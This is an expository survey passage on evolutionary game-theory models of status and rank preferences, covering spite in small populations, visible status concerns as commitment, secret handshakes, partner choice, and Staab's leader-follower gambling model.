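Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's test to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, that can divide a resource peacefully or fight over it. Players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions that selfish players would accept. For example, suppose a peaceful division would give one country 40 and its only neighbour 60, while a war would leave each with 35 on average. A selfish government would accept the 40, but one that cares only about the gap between the two countries would prefer war, because on average it would lose 5 and its neighbour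 would lose 25.

### Negative relatedness and local competition

Biologists reached the same weight by another route. In 1970 W. D. Hamilton asked whether spite could evolve in animals. Hamilton's theory of kin selection measures relatedness by comparing how likely another individual is to carry the actor's gene with how common the gene is in the population. If one individual among N carries the gene, its frequency is 1/N, and nobody else has it. Relatedness to the others is then

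(0 − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N) = −1/(N − 1)

With negative relatedness, harming others helps the gene to spread when the harm, divided by N − 1, exceeds the actor's own loss, as in the output game. Like relatedness, the assortativity index σ is −1/(N − 1) here, because a resident meets other residents with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1) and the mutant meets only residents.

Biologists doubted that this could explain much. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) recounts a 1970s dispute over whether birds defend territories out of spite. Mathematical models of the time supported only a little indiscriminate spite, and only in small populations.

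Morgan and Steiglitz found a way for spite to spread in an infinite population. In their model, two individuals meet, and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's type, with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. The individual that a spiteful player harms is now the same one that it may convert, so the rest of the population no longer dilutes the effect. They also allow for a mixture in which a share α of selection works through these direct comparisons and the rest through average payoffs. Types then spread as if their payoff were

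own payoff − α × opponent's payoff

Morgan and Steiglitz simulated a hawk-dove game among 1,000 individuals in which two-thirds would play hawk under ordinary selection. With α = 0.1 the number of hawks settled at 815, and with α = 0.2 hawks took over completely. α doesn't depend on population size, so this effect doesn't fade as N grows. But the effect requires that losing to a particular opponent harms the loser beyond the lost payoff, and Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in real animal populations.

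Competition among neighbours can have a similar effect, but neighbours are often relatives. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, study competition and relatedness together. Their model has infinitely many islands with n adults each, who play a game whose payoffs affect how many offspring they have. A fraction m of the offspring migrate, and all the young compete for the places that open up. A neighbour's success means more competitors for one's children, which favours caring about one's payoff lead. But a neighbour may also carry the same trait, which favours the Kantian concern. When payoffs have only a small effect on fitness, the preference that no other can displace combines both concerns with ordinary self-interest.

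In the simplest genetic case, where all adults die after breeding, the effects of relatedness and competition between neighbours cancel out. With two adults per island and half the offspring migrating, relatedness and the coefficient that measures this competition are both 1/7. In the output game these people would produce 1/3, the same as selfish people, although their utility includes a concern with getting ahead. If some adults survive to the next period, relatedness is higher and people behave more cooperatively than selfish people would.

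But competition outweighs relatedness if children acquire preferences by copying successful adults. Suppose no child automatically adopts its parent's type and half of the children look outside their island for an adult to copy. Competition between two neighbours then has a coefficient of 1/3, while relatedness is still 1/7. The neighbours would each produce 0.357 in the output game, which corresponds to a status weight of 1/5. For groups of ten, the weight falls to 1/29.

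War between islands has the opposite effect, because successful neighbours make useful allies. In one version of the model, an island's strength depends on its total payoff and half the offspring migrate. The weight on a neighbour's payoff turns from negative to positive once the risk of war in each generation exceeds 1/4 for groups of two, or 1/20 for groups of ten. Living in small groups therefore makes people status-seeking only if neighbours compete with one another more than they stand together against outsiders.

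In a more recent model, spite becomes more common as the population grows. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. They call a strategy spiteful if it offers little and demands a lot. Prejudiced players treat others of their kind better and outsiders worse, by an amount *e*. With a low offer of 0.1 and a high demand of 0.5, spite is rare until *e* reaches 0.2, then rises abruptly. Among 100 players under strong selection, about half end up spiteful.

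The threshold arises because two prejudiced spiteful players who meet each raise their offer to 0.1 + *e* and lower their demand to 0.5 − *e*. If *e* is below 0.2, they refuse each other's offers and get nothing. If *e* is 0.2 or more, they accept, and each earns the full sum over the two roles. The strategy therefore succeeds when its users stop being spiteful to one another. Patra and colleagues also tried a version in which prejudiced players were hostile to outsiders but did not favour their own kind, and the jump disappeared. Their result depends on players recognising each other's type, whereas Schaffer's holds when types are hidden and weakens as N grows.

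### Stable actions and status-seeking minds

Like the theorems about large populations, Schaffer's test restricts only behaviour. Alger and colleagues similarly prove for preferences in their island model that a utility function resists every invader exactly when all the actions it leads to in equilibrium do. In a population of eleven, a firm that simply likes producing 0.345 does as well as one with a status weight of 1/10. So does a firm that maximises the Kantian formula with σ = −1/10, although its utility doesn't include the rival's profit, and Vega-Redondo's firms don't maximise anything.

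Unlike fixed actions, preferences let residents respond to a mutant. In a small population each resident meets the mutant fairly often, so residents who know it is there may adjust their output even if they can't tell which firm it is. In the output game, a small adjustment doesn't change the stable output. At that output, a slight change by the mutant has almost no effect on its lead over the residents. A slight change by the residents has almost no effect either, because equal outputs always bring equal profits. The calculation would be different if residents could recognise the mutant and respond to it alone.

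A status preference has the advantage of working in more than one game. In a population of eleven that plays in pairs, a weight of 1/10 leads to the stable output in a market (0.345), the stable spending in a contest and the stable share of hawk play in a fight, whereas a taste for producing 0.345 is useful only in the market.

But the right status weight depends on how many people play together and on the size of the population in which selection acts. In a population of 21, it is 1/20 when people play in pairs, 1/5 in groups of five and 1 when everyone plays together. Someone with a fixed weight will be too competitive in some settings or not competitive enough in others. A weight of 1/10 suits pairs in a village of eleven, but it would lower its holder's fitness among strangers in a large city.

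## The case that visible status concerns pay as a commitment

Among strangers in a large city, a status concern lowers its holder's fitness because nobody can tell who has it. Suppose instead that the concern is visible. In the output game, a selfish firm that recognizes its rival as a status-seeker expects it to produce more than 1/3, and the best reply to a larger output is a smaller one. The selfish firm therefore produces less, which keeps the price higher and lets the status-seeker sell its extra output at a profit.

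If each firm knows the other's preference and both choose their best output, they produce

status-seeker: (1 + θ)/(3 + θ)

selfish rival: 1/(3 + θ)

The price is also 1/(3 + θ), so the status-seeker earns (1 + θ)/(3 + θ)² and the rival earns 1/(3 + θ)².

| Status weight θ | Status-seeker's output | Rival's output | Status-seeker's fitness | Rival's fitness | Status-seeker's fitness if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
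| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.1111 | 0.1111 | 0.1111 |
| 1/10 | 0.355 | 0.323 | 0.1145 | 0.1041 | 0.1108 |
| 1/3 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.1200 | 0.0900 | 0.1080 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |

At θ = 1 the status-seeker earns 1/8, the most that any firm can earn against a rival that always gives its best reply. A selfish firm can't earn this much by announcing that it will produce 1/2. If the rival believed the announcement and produced 1/4, the firm would do better to produce 3/8, and the rival knows it. The status-seeker needs no announcement because it prefers to produce 1/2. Thomas Schelling described the value of this kind of commitment in 1960.

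Even a weak concern for status benefits its holder if others can see it. A small visible concern θ raises its holder's fitness by about θ/27, while a hidden one lowers it by θ²/36. At θ = 1/10, the visible concern raises fitness by 3 per cent, which is twelve times the loss from the same concern when hidden.

### How strong the concern becomes

As status-seekers spread, they meet one another more often, and neither gives way when they do. In a population with only two visible types, selfish firms and status-seekers with θ = 1, two selfish firms earn 1/9 each when paired, and two status-seekers earn nothing. In a mixed pair, the status-seeker earns 1/8 and the selfish firm 1/16. Status-seekers spread until they make up 2/11 of the population, where both types average 0.102. A firm with a moderate weight of θ = 1/3 would average 0.108 there, so it can invade.

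The best weight to have depends on the rival's. Against a rival with a visible weight of θ it is

(1 − θ)/(1 + 3θ)

The best weight is 1 against a selfish rival, which readily cuts its output, and 0 against a rival with θ = 1, which produces 1/2 whatever happens, so trying to intimidate it only lowers the price. A weight of θ = 1/3 is the best reply to itself, and it is the stable weight among visible types that differ only in θ.

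With this weight, all firms produce 3/8 and earn 3/32 each, about 16 per cent less than selfish firms earn when they face each other. A selfish newcomer would earn even less, 9/100, because the residents would recognise it and raise their output to 0.4, so no firm gains by being the only one to give up its status concern.

The result doesn't depend on subtracting the rival's profit. In *Interdependent Preference Formation*, Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997) work through the same game with a firm that maximises its own profit multiplied by the ratio of that profit to the average. Against a selfish rival, this firm produces 0.41 and the rival cuts back to 0.29. The firm earns 0.121 and the rival earns 0.086.

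They also let a whole population draw on one resource, such as a fishery, and find that people who care about relative payoffs earn strictly more than those who don't, whatever the mix of the two. If types that earn more spread, only status-seekers remain. A population of status-seekers can still earn less than a selfish one. In a market of ten selfish firms, each would earn 0.0083. A lone firm that visibly seeks status, maximizing its own profit minus half of its rivals' average, earns 0.0113, but if all ten firms do this, each earns 0.0045.

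Far-sighted parents might hesitate to raise status-seeking children, because such a child would outdo selfish neighbours but could still end up poorer than if everyone had remained selfish. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi find that in some of these games far-sighted parents instil a concern for status anyway.

### Who earns more, the selfish player or the status-seeker?

The same three economists looked for general conditions in another paper. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, consider games that treat all players alike, with payoffs that are never negative. Some players are selfish. The others have the utility

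F(own payoff, own payoff ÷ average payoff)

where F can be any function that increases in both arguments, so the status concern may be weak or strong. They then compare what the two kinds of player earn in the same game.

With strategic complements, a lone status-seeker always earns more than its selfish opponents unless they all choose the same action. To prove this for two players, suppose the selfish player chooses *a* and the status-seeker chooses a different action, *b*. Since *a* is a best reply to *b*, a player facing *b* loses nothing by switching from *b* to *a*. Complementarity makes the same switch strictly more valuable to a player facing *a*, as the status-seeker does. The status-seeker could therefore raise its own payoff by copying its opponent, and their payoffs would then be equal. If it were behind or level, it would copy, because doing so would raise its payoff without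 worsening its relative position. So if it chooses *b* in equilibrium, it must be earning more than its opponent.

Strategic substitutes require more assumptions. A higher action by one player must always hurt the others (or always help them), and the selfish version of the game must have no equilibrium in which players act differently. Suppose a status-seeking firm competes with a selfish one under these conditions, and the selfish firm produces more. The status-seeker could hurt its rival by raising its own output, so if it doesn't, the extra output must reduce its profit. Its profit-maximising output is in fact lower than the one it has chosen. If both firms then took turns responding selfishly, the status-seeker would cut its output, the other firm would expand, and this would repeat until they settled at an unequal equilibrium of the selfish game. The assumptions rule out such an equilibrium,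 so the selfish firm can't have been the larger producer. Cournot markets satisfy the conditions for a wide range of demand and cost curves.

When there are several status-seekers and several selfish players, Koçkesen and colleagues must also assume that payoffs within a game always rise or always fall with a player's action. They consider only equilibria in which players of the same type act alike. Hehenkamp (2006), in *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, shows that the advantage extends to some games in which actions are neither complements throughout nor substitutes throughout.

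Owners of firms can create such preferences on purpose. John Vickers showed in 1984, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, that an owner may profit from hiring a manager whose goal isn't profit alone. Koçkesen and colleagues model a Cournot market in which one owner can base a manager's pay on a mix of profit and relative profit, and the rival can see the contract. In equilibrium the owner always puts some weight on relative profit, even though the owner wants only money.

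### Beating the opponent is not the same as beating the population

These theorems compare a status-seeker with the people it is playing against. That comparison is enough when the whole population plays together. But in large populations that meet in pairs, a status-seeker has to do better than selfish players do with each other, and the theorem for complements doesn't establish that.

Price competition between firms with different products shows the gap. Let the first firm set a price p and the second a price q, so that the first earns p(1 − p + q/2) and the second earns q(1 − q + p/2). Prices are complements here, because a firm can charge more when its rival does. Two selfish firms each charge 2/3 and earn 0.444. A firm that cares only about the difference in profits charges 1/2, and its selfish rival lowers its price to 5/8. The status-seeker then earns 0.406 and the rival 0.391. The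 status-seeker is ahead, as the theorem requires, but the lower prices leave both firms below 0.444. If these two firms were the whole population, the concern for status would spread. In a large population paired at random, it would die out, and the stable weight is −1/3, which means some goodwill toward the rival. Firms with that weight charge 3/4 and earn 0.469.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, explain the direction of selection in such pairs. A departure from selfishness affects its holder's payoff directly, through the holder's own action, and indirectly, through the opponent's response. The direct effect of a slight departure is negligible, as it is when preferences are hidden, so the sign of the indirect effect determines whether the departure raises the holder's payoff. Applied to status, their condition implies that selection favours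 some concern to get ahead when actions are strategic substitutes, and some goodwill when they are complements. This holds whether the players' actions help or harm each other, because a status-seeker shifts its action in whichever direction is worse for the opponent.

Heifetz and colleagues also ask whether a population would actually reach the stable weight from any starting mix. They use a game in which each player earns

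x(α − by − x)

where b measures how much the other player's action y interferes. The output game has α = b = 1. Starting from any distribution that includes all status weights between −1 and 1, the population converges on

b/(2 + b)

provided that b lies between −1/2 and 2/5 and isn't zero. Their proof works by eliminating weights that do worse than some other weight against every rival still in the running. In the output game this procedure stalls. Every weight between 0 and 1 is the best one to have against some other weight in that range, so none of them drops out. A population at 1/3 would resist invaders, but the proof gives no assurance that a population which started elsewhere would get there.

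A greater weakness of the argument is that it applies to almost any distortion. In a companion paper, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed that in almost every game, and for almost every family of departures from selfishness, some amount of departure benefits its holder if others can see it. Overconfidence, for example, works as well as envy. A firm that wants only profit but wrongly believes the market to be a quarter larger than it is produces 1/2 against a selfish rival who knows of the mistake. The rival cuts its output to 1/4, as it would against a firm with θ = 1. Commitment can therefore explain why people aren't purely selfish, but not why they care about status in particular.

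### When the commitment backfires

A status-seeker can also scare opponents away from outcomes it would have benefited from. Koçkesen and colleagues give an example with three actions. Each cell shows the selfish player's payoff first, then the status-seeker's.

| | Status-seeker plays 1 | Status-seeker plays 2 | Status-seeker plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish player plays 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1/2 | 3, 2 |
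| Selfish player plays 2 | 1/2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Selfish player plays 3 | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Two selfish players would have three equilibria: one in which the row player gets 3 and the column player 2, one with these payoffs reversed, and one in which each gets 1. Suppose the column player instead maximises its own payoff multiplied by the ratio of that payoff to the average. Where it would get 3 and the row player 2, it now prefers to switch to action 2, which gives it 2 and the row player 0. Where each would get 1, it prefers to switch to action 1, which keeps its own payoff at 1 and cuts the row player's to 1/2. The selfish row player foresees both switches, so neither outcome can last. In the only remaining equilibrium, the selfish player gets 3 and the status-seeker 2.

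The example also separates visible status-seeking from the spite that selection favors in small populations. Economists say a game has a spiteful effect if a player at an equilibrium can deviate in a way that lowers the others' payoffs more than their own. Without this effect, a status-seeker gains no advantage. Suppose the status-seeker isn't ahead at a selfish equilibrium. If every deviation lowers its payoff at least as much as the rival's, no deviation improves its payoff or its relative position, so the same actions remain an equilibrium and the status-seeker is still not ahead.

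But the spiteful effect isn't enough. In the three-action game, the status-seeker does worse even though a spiteful deviation is available at all three selfish equilibria. Calculations of the spiteful effect, like Schaffer's test of stability, hold the opponents' actions fixed while one player deviates. When opponents can see that a player seeks status, they change their own actions, and may settle on an equilibrium they previously had no reason to favor.

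The hawk-dove game fails for a different reason. In the version that Koçkesen and colleagues use, two doves get 10 each, two hawks get 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 15 and the dove gets 5. The actions are substitutes, but the game between selfish players has equilibria where one plays hawk and the other plays dove. A mild status-seeker facing a hawk may prefer getting 5 while the hawk gets 15 to both getting 1, and so plays dove. Making its preferences visible doesn't help, because the opponent can see that it would play dove against a hawk.

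If a player's utility is its own payoff minus θ times the opponent's, as in the output game, it prefers fighting a hawk to playing dove once θ exceeds 2/7. A selfish opponent then does better to play dove. The commitment therefore works in games of this kind only if the concern for status is strong enough, and two players whose concern is that strong fight each other and get 1 each.

### How much the opponent has to see

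Status concerns can be an advantage even when rivals rarely notice them. If rivals in the output game recognise a status-seeker in only one meeting out of ten and otherwise produce 1/3, a newcomer with any positive status weight θ up to about 0.13 still earns more than the selfish residents. This is because the gain from being recognised grows in proportion to θ, while the loss from going unrecognised is tiny when θ is small. Heifetz and colleagues prove something similar for people who overestimate the return on their own actions. In the long run, the population keeps some of this bias as long as others notice it in some fraction of encounters, however small.

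It is less clear how people come to see each other's preferences. They may find out by playing. If two firms meet for many rounds and each responds to the other's last output, they end up at the same equilibrium as if they had known each other's preferences from the start. But this only works if the firms are short-sighted. A selfish firm that thought ahead could hold its output at 1/2 until its rival gave way, and so get the benefit of a status concern without having one.

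Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that feelings are hard to fake because they produce involuntary physical signs, such as a liar's blush. Someone who could control such reactions might deceive others, but as Heifetz and colleagues relate the argument, that person would also react more slowly to predators and enemies. If a status concern shows in a similar way, selfish people can't imitate it without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Opponents have good reason to ignore a status concern that people merely claim to have.

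Visibility also matters when status rests on esteem rather than payoffs. In *Social Rewards, Externalities and Stable Preferences*, Fershtman and Weiss (1996) imagine a society that admires or despises people according to how their level of some activity compares with the average. Some people care about this esteem and others don't, but fitness depends only on money. People meet in random pairs, and each can tell whether the other cares about esteem. Fershtman and Weiss assume that when one person does slightly more of the activity, the partner always responds in a way that benefits that person.

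If society mildly admires the activity, people who care about esteem do more of it than selfish people would. The partner's response more than makes up for the income they lose by doing so, and the concern for esteem is stable. If society despises the activity, they do less of it, which lowers their income directly. The partner's response lowers it further, so they die out.

In the worked example, selfish people choose an activity level of 1 and earn 1/2. The parameter γ, which lies between −1/2 and 1/2, measures how strongly one partner's activity changes the return on the other's. When activity doesn't harm the wider society, caring about esteem is stable if the admiration for each extra unit of activity is below γ², which is 0.16 when γ = 0.4. At that value of γ, and leaving aside effects on the wider society, admiration of 0.1 raises the income of a lone person who cares about esteem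 from 0.500 to 0.514, while contempt of the same strength lowers it to 0.476.

Fershtman and Weiss conclude that prestige can encourage schooling, but that restraining polluters takes laws because contempt can't do it. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about how partners respond. It also requires people to recognise who cares about esteem, and Fershtman and Weiss accept that concern for esteem wouldn't survive without that recognition.

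### Newcomers who recognise their own kind

So far the mutants have differed from residents only in how much they mind an opponent's success. If any preference can arise, mutants can invade the population at θ = 1/3. A mutant that is indifferent between all outcomes has every action as a best reply, so it can produce 3/8 against residents and 1/4 against other mutants. Since residents also produce 3/8 against each other, they have no reason to treat the mutant differently, and it earns 3/32 against them, as they do against each other. Against other mutants it earns 1/8. Its average payoff is therefore higher than the residents' at every population share, and it spreads.

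Arthur Robson described such a mutant in 1990, and biologists and economists call its strategy the secret handshake. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya turned the idea into a theorem for games with finitely many actions. If players see each other's preferences and every preference is possible, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that it gives the highest payoff two players can reach by acting alike. Status-seekers in the output game do not reach an efficient outcome at any θ above 0. Neither do selfish firms, which earn 1/9 when they could earn 1/8.

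Some visible types can sustain an efficient outcome. One such type answers an output of 1/4 with 1/4 and any other output y with 1 − y, which drives the price to zero. Two such firms can earn 1/8 each, and a newcomer that produces more earns nothing against them. Like a concern for status, this is a visible commitment that works by threatening both sides with a loss. But the threat applies only to firms that take more than their share, so the type is more like the reciprocators of the early models than a status-seeker.

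Stability is harder to achieve with more players. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-Player Games*, allow several kinds of mutants to enter at once and find that the more kinds there are, the more efficient the resident outcome has to be. In two-player games, a strict equilibrium that is efficient enough survives any number of kinds. In larger games, a group of mutants can sometimes deviate together and escape punishment. An outcome is safe against all kinds of mutants if every group that deviates from it lowers its own total payoff.

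The weight the efficiency theorem deserves depends on how plausible such mutants are. They have to recognise their own kind and keep two habits. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a study from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that this takes more mental machinery than either a fixed habit or a simple utility function. If complexity reduces fitness, mutants may lose more from it than they gain from the handshake while they are rare and seldom meet each other.

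Commitment can also work against status-seekers. The study adds visible types that take the same action whoever they meet. A firm known always to produce 1/3 won't cut its output when it meets a status-seeker, so the status-seeker loses θ²/36, just as it would if its own preference were hidden. A population of these fixed-output firms is neutrally stable, and so is the population with θ = 1/3. Within a single game, any penalty for complexity breaks this tie in favour of the fixed-output firms.

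Status-seeking reappears in the study's simulations when they include two different games. In one run, strongly competitive games were mixed with games in which players helped each other slightly. Spiteful preferences took over even when only about a tenth of the games were competitive. But the penalty in these runs was 0.002 for each habit and 0.00001 for the ability to reason, a ratio of 200 to 1. The researchers chose a penalty per habit that was about the smallest that reliably produced such preferences, and they concede that it may look unrealistically large.

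### Opponents who can walk away

Visibility also hurts status-seekers by letting others avoid them. Wang and Wu assume that a match lasts only if no two people would both prefer to leave their partners and team up. Under this assumption, status-seekers lose their advantage in the output game when preferences are visible. A selfish firm earns 9/100 with a partner whose status weight is 1/3, and 1/9 with another selfish firm. Any two selfish firms with status-seeking partners would therefore leave them for each other. The status-seekers are left to match with one another and earn 3/32, less than the 1/9 earned by the selfish firms, which they could have exploited under random matching.

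Wang and Wu's general result supports the same conclusion, although it isn't specific to status-seekers. If the equilibrium that two members of a type would jointly like best gives them less than the highest total payoff, some other type does at least as well in every stable arrangement and better in some. In the output game, this condition holds for selfish firms and for firms with any positive status weight.

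Two kinds of preference prevail in their model when types are visible. People with the first insist on efficient play and, within that limit, pursue their own payoff. People with the second care about the total payoff, but only when they deal with others who share their preference. If people can't observe each other's preferences directly, only the second is sure to keep its advantage. It involves a sort of rivalry, since people who have it place no value on dealing with outsiders, but they don't want to do better than their partners.

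This objection is strongest where people can choose whom they deal with. A reputation for needing to come out on top could badly hurt someone's chances of finding friends, a spouse or business partners. The objection is weaker among rivals who can't avoid each other, so the commitment argument is most convincing for them. Firms don't choose their competitors, for example, and neighbours who fish the same lake can't easily replace each other.

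### Learners in repeated games

Rivals who are stuck together usually meet repeatedly, which gives them other ways to influence each other. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of players who gradually adjust their strategies in a long repeated game. A selfish learner adopts a small change in strategy if the change raises its own payoff. The alternative learner tries to raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and to narrow the gap when they are far apart.

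In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 2, only about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation. When one of the two was a fairness-minded learner, most pairs did. The fairness-minded learner begins to cooperate only if its partner does, which makes cooperation the best reply even for a selfish partner. As in the output game, a player benefits from pursuing a goal other than its own payoff because the opponent adjusts to it. Here, however, the opponent adjusts by cooperating, so both players gain.

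McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete. Selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 opportunities to adjust before selection acted on their payoffs. With more than about 60, fairness-minded learning took over from any starting mix in most of the games they tried. The exceptions were games where selfish learners already reached the highest total payoff, for instance by settling into different roles. Fairness-minded learners had to value both the total payoff and equality. Selfish partners exploited learners that valued only the total, and learners that valued only equality ended up with equal but low payoffs.

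The simulations didn't include a learner that tries to get ahead, so they don't show how one would fare. Like a status-seeker, the fairness-minded rule resists falling behind, but it gives up a lead as readily as it closes a deficit.

People in an experiment that McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed behaved more like the fairness-minded learner. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponents were computer programs, and they would have earned the most by always cooperating. Against a generous program, their cooperation rate rose from about 31 per cent in the opening rounds to 85 per cent at the end. Against a program designed to take the larger share of any gains, it stayed at about a third, even though cooperation paid just as well. Refusing to let the other side pull ahead fits a concern for status and a taste for fairness equally well. The high cooperation with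 the generous program is harder to reconcile with a strong wish to win, because participants could have finished ahead of it by cooperating less.

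## The case that rank preferences settle who leads and who yields

Some joint tasks need one person to lead and another to follow. Two hunters may come home with nothing if both insist on choosing the route, or if each waits for the other to choose. If they can see which of them is richer, they can avoid this by letting the richer one lead. In *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games*, Manuel Staab asks whether identical people would take risks just to create differences in wealth, and whether selection would leave them caring about rank. In his model everybody can see what others consume but not their preferences, whereas the commitment argument required rivals to see a status-seeker's preferences.

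Everyone starts with the same consumption and may accept any fair gamble over it, meaning one that leaves average consumption unchanged. People then meet at random, observe each other's consumption, and choose to lead or to yield. If one leads and the other yields, the leader gets a large amount of a "social good", such as influence or access to mates, and the follower gets a smaller amount. If both do the same thing, neither gets any. Fitness f(c, s) rises with consumption c and the social good s, with diminishing returns. A fair gamble therefore lowers expected fitness unless it also changes what happens in the meetings.

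### Why equals get in each other's way

In Staab's worked example, the leader gets 5 and the follower gets 1. Identical strangers cannot tell who should lead, so in the only equilibrium where they all behave alike, each decides at random. Each leads with probability 5/6, which makes the expected payoff from leading (5 × 1/6) equal to that from yielding (1 × 5/6). Both try to lead in 25 of 36 meetings, and both yield in 1 of 36. The average payoff is 5/6, whereas with clear roles the average would be 3 and even the follower would get 1.

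Suppose that consumption varies a little, for whatever reason, and that the residents ignore this and go on choosing at random. A mutant arrives that leads when it is richer than the other person and yields when it is poorer. Against residents it earns 5/6, as any other strategy would. But two mutants always take different roles, so they average 3, while a resident who meets a mutant averages only 13/6, and the mutants spread. Staab concludes that a stable type can't ignore visible differences in consumption.

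### Gambling for a place

If everyone consumes the same amount, differences in consumption can't settle who leads and who yields. Suppose the residents would let a richer person lead, but none of them gambles. Let the endowment be 1 and let fitness be 2 log(c · s), with natural logarithms, as in Staab's example. A mutant bets a hundredth of its endowment on a coin toss. Diminishing returns lower its expected fitness by 0.0001, but the bet gives it a clear role in every meeting with a resident. It always leads if it wins, with a fitness of 3.24, and always yields if it loses, with a fitness of −0.02. Residents who meet one another average at most −0.36, so even a mutant that loses the bet does better.

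The same opportunity arises whenever several people have exactly the same consumption, because anyone whose consumption shifts slightly avoids conflict with the others. In a stable population, gambles must therefore spread people out so that ties practically never occur.

The rank preference comes from calculating what consumption is worth under this convention. Someone with consumption c meets a poorer person with probability G(c), the share of people who consume c or less, and leads. Otherwise they meet a richer person and yield. Expected fitness is then

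v(c, G(c)) = G(c) · f(c, high) + (1 − G(c)) · f(c, low)

where "high" and "low" are what the leader and the follower get. Someone who maximises v therefore has a rank preference.

At equilibrium, v must be a straight line over the consumption levels that people actually reach. If it curved upwards somewhere, people there would gain by gambling more. If it curved downwards, they would gain by gambling less. In the example,

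v = 2 log c + 2 G(c) log 5

The logarithm curves downwards, so rank has to rise faster and faster with consumption to straighten the line. At the lowest level that anyone reaches, *a*, the line must also be as steep as 2 log c. If it were steeper, people would gain by gambling across that point, and if it were less steep, rank would have to fall as consumption rose. These conditions give

G(c) = (c/a − 1 − log(c/a)) / log 5

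which reaches 1 when c is about 3.99 times *a*. Since fair gambles leave average consumption at 1, the lowest level is about 0.36 and the highest about 1.43. Staab borrows a theorem of Debraj Ray and Arthur Robson to show that there is only one such distribution.

| Consumption | Share of people at or below it | Fitness when yielding | Fitness when leading | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
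| 0.36 | 0% | −2.05 | 1.17 | −2.05 |
| 0.60 | 10% | −1.02 | 2.20 | −0.71 |
| 0.80 | 27% | −0.45 | 2.77 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 0.00 | 3.22 | 1.52 |
| 1.20 | 71% | 0.36 | 3.58 | 2.64 |
| 1.43 | 100% | 0.72 | 3.94 | 3.94 |

The spread is much wider than coordination requires. If people can notice small differences, bets of a hundredth of the endowment would settle who leads almost as well. But if everyone were that close together, a slightly larger win would move a person past nearly all the others, so people raise their stakes until doing so no longer benefits them. If they could assign roles without losing anything, they would average 1.61. With the gambling they average 1.52, so competition for rank lowers the average by about 0.09.

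Staab suggests reading the gambles loosely, for instance as risky foraging or the dangerous exploits of young men. They might also represent the fights by which animals establish a hierarchy. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, animals may fight while a hierarchy is forming but can settle later conflicts without fighting.

### Cautious gamblers and the opposite convention

Expected fitness is a straight line within the range, so all fair gambles that stay inside it are equally good. Suppose a few mutants gamble only between 0.9 and 1.1. They average 1.52, like everyone else, and the residents gamble slightly more, which restores the overall distribution. Staab describes these cautious mutants as hiding among the risk-takers. A reckless mutant that stakes 0.8 on a coin toss can't hide, because it ends up with 0.2 or 1.8, both outside the range, and averages only 0.59.

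The resident type is therefore neutrally stable. Staab (2020), in *The Evolution of Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games*, claimed full evolutionary stability, but the 2023 version weakened that claim. Selection maintains the population's overall distribution without giving everyone the same appetite for risk.

A population can also settle on the opposite convention, in which the poorer person leads. If everyone else follows it, a rich person who tries to lead collides with poorer people who are also leading. The same reasoning about gambles applies, but consumption now ranges from about 0.30 to 3.80. Most people end up below the average, and a few consume several times as much as the rest.

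| Arrangement | Range of consumption | Average social good | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random roles, no gambling | 1 | 5/6 | at most −0.36 |
| Richer person leads | 0.36 to 1.43 | 3 | 1.52 |
| Poorer person leads | 0.30 to 3.80 | 3 | 1.20 |
| Free cue assigns roles, no gambling | 1 | 3 | 1.61 |

The poorer-leads convention is worse for everyone on average in this example, but no mutant can profit by breaking it alone.

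This is awkward for an explanation of status-seeking, because the stable utility now puts the leader's reward on the other side:

G(c) · f(c, low) + (1 − G(c)) · f(c, high)

For a given level of consumption, a higher rank makes such a person worse off. The richest still have the highest fitness, and such a person still wants to consume more, but they would prefer everyone else to be richer too. Staab's model thus explains why people might pay attention to rank, but not why they would want a high one.

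### Past success as the cue

The direction of the convention is easier to explain if leading raises a person's status. In *Conditioned Actions in Strategic Coordination Games*, Engseld (2005) defines status as a running average of a player's earnings from earlier games. Two leaders who meet get nothing, and a leader who meets a follower gets 1. The rewards for following a leader and for both yielding vary from period to period. Players see one another imperfectly and can base their choice on status or on an inborn trait such as height.

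If the less successful person leads, the higher payoff from leading makes that person more successful, until they have to yield. Differences in status shrink, people find it harder to tell who should lead, and more meetings fail. If the more successful person leads, success brings further success and the differences grow. Engseld therefore analyses only this rule, called the Villain strategy. Staab's poorer-leads convention avoids the problem because winnings from the meetings don't change the consumption that others see. If people could turn influence into visible wealth, the convention would tend to undermine itself in the same way.

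However, models that use past results can also allow the reverse order. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes work by Van Doorn and co-workers on animals of equal ability that remember earlier contests. In some equilibria, winners become more aggressive and losers less so, but in a "paradoxical" one the loser of a fight takes the higher position.

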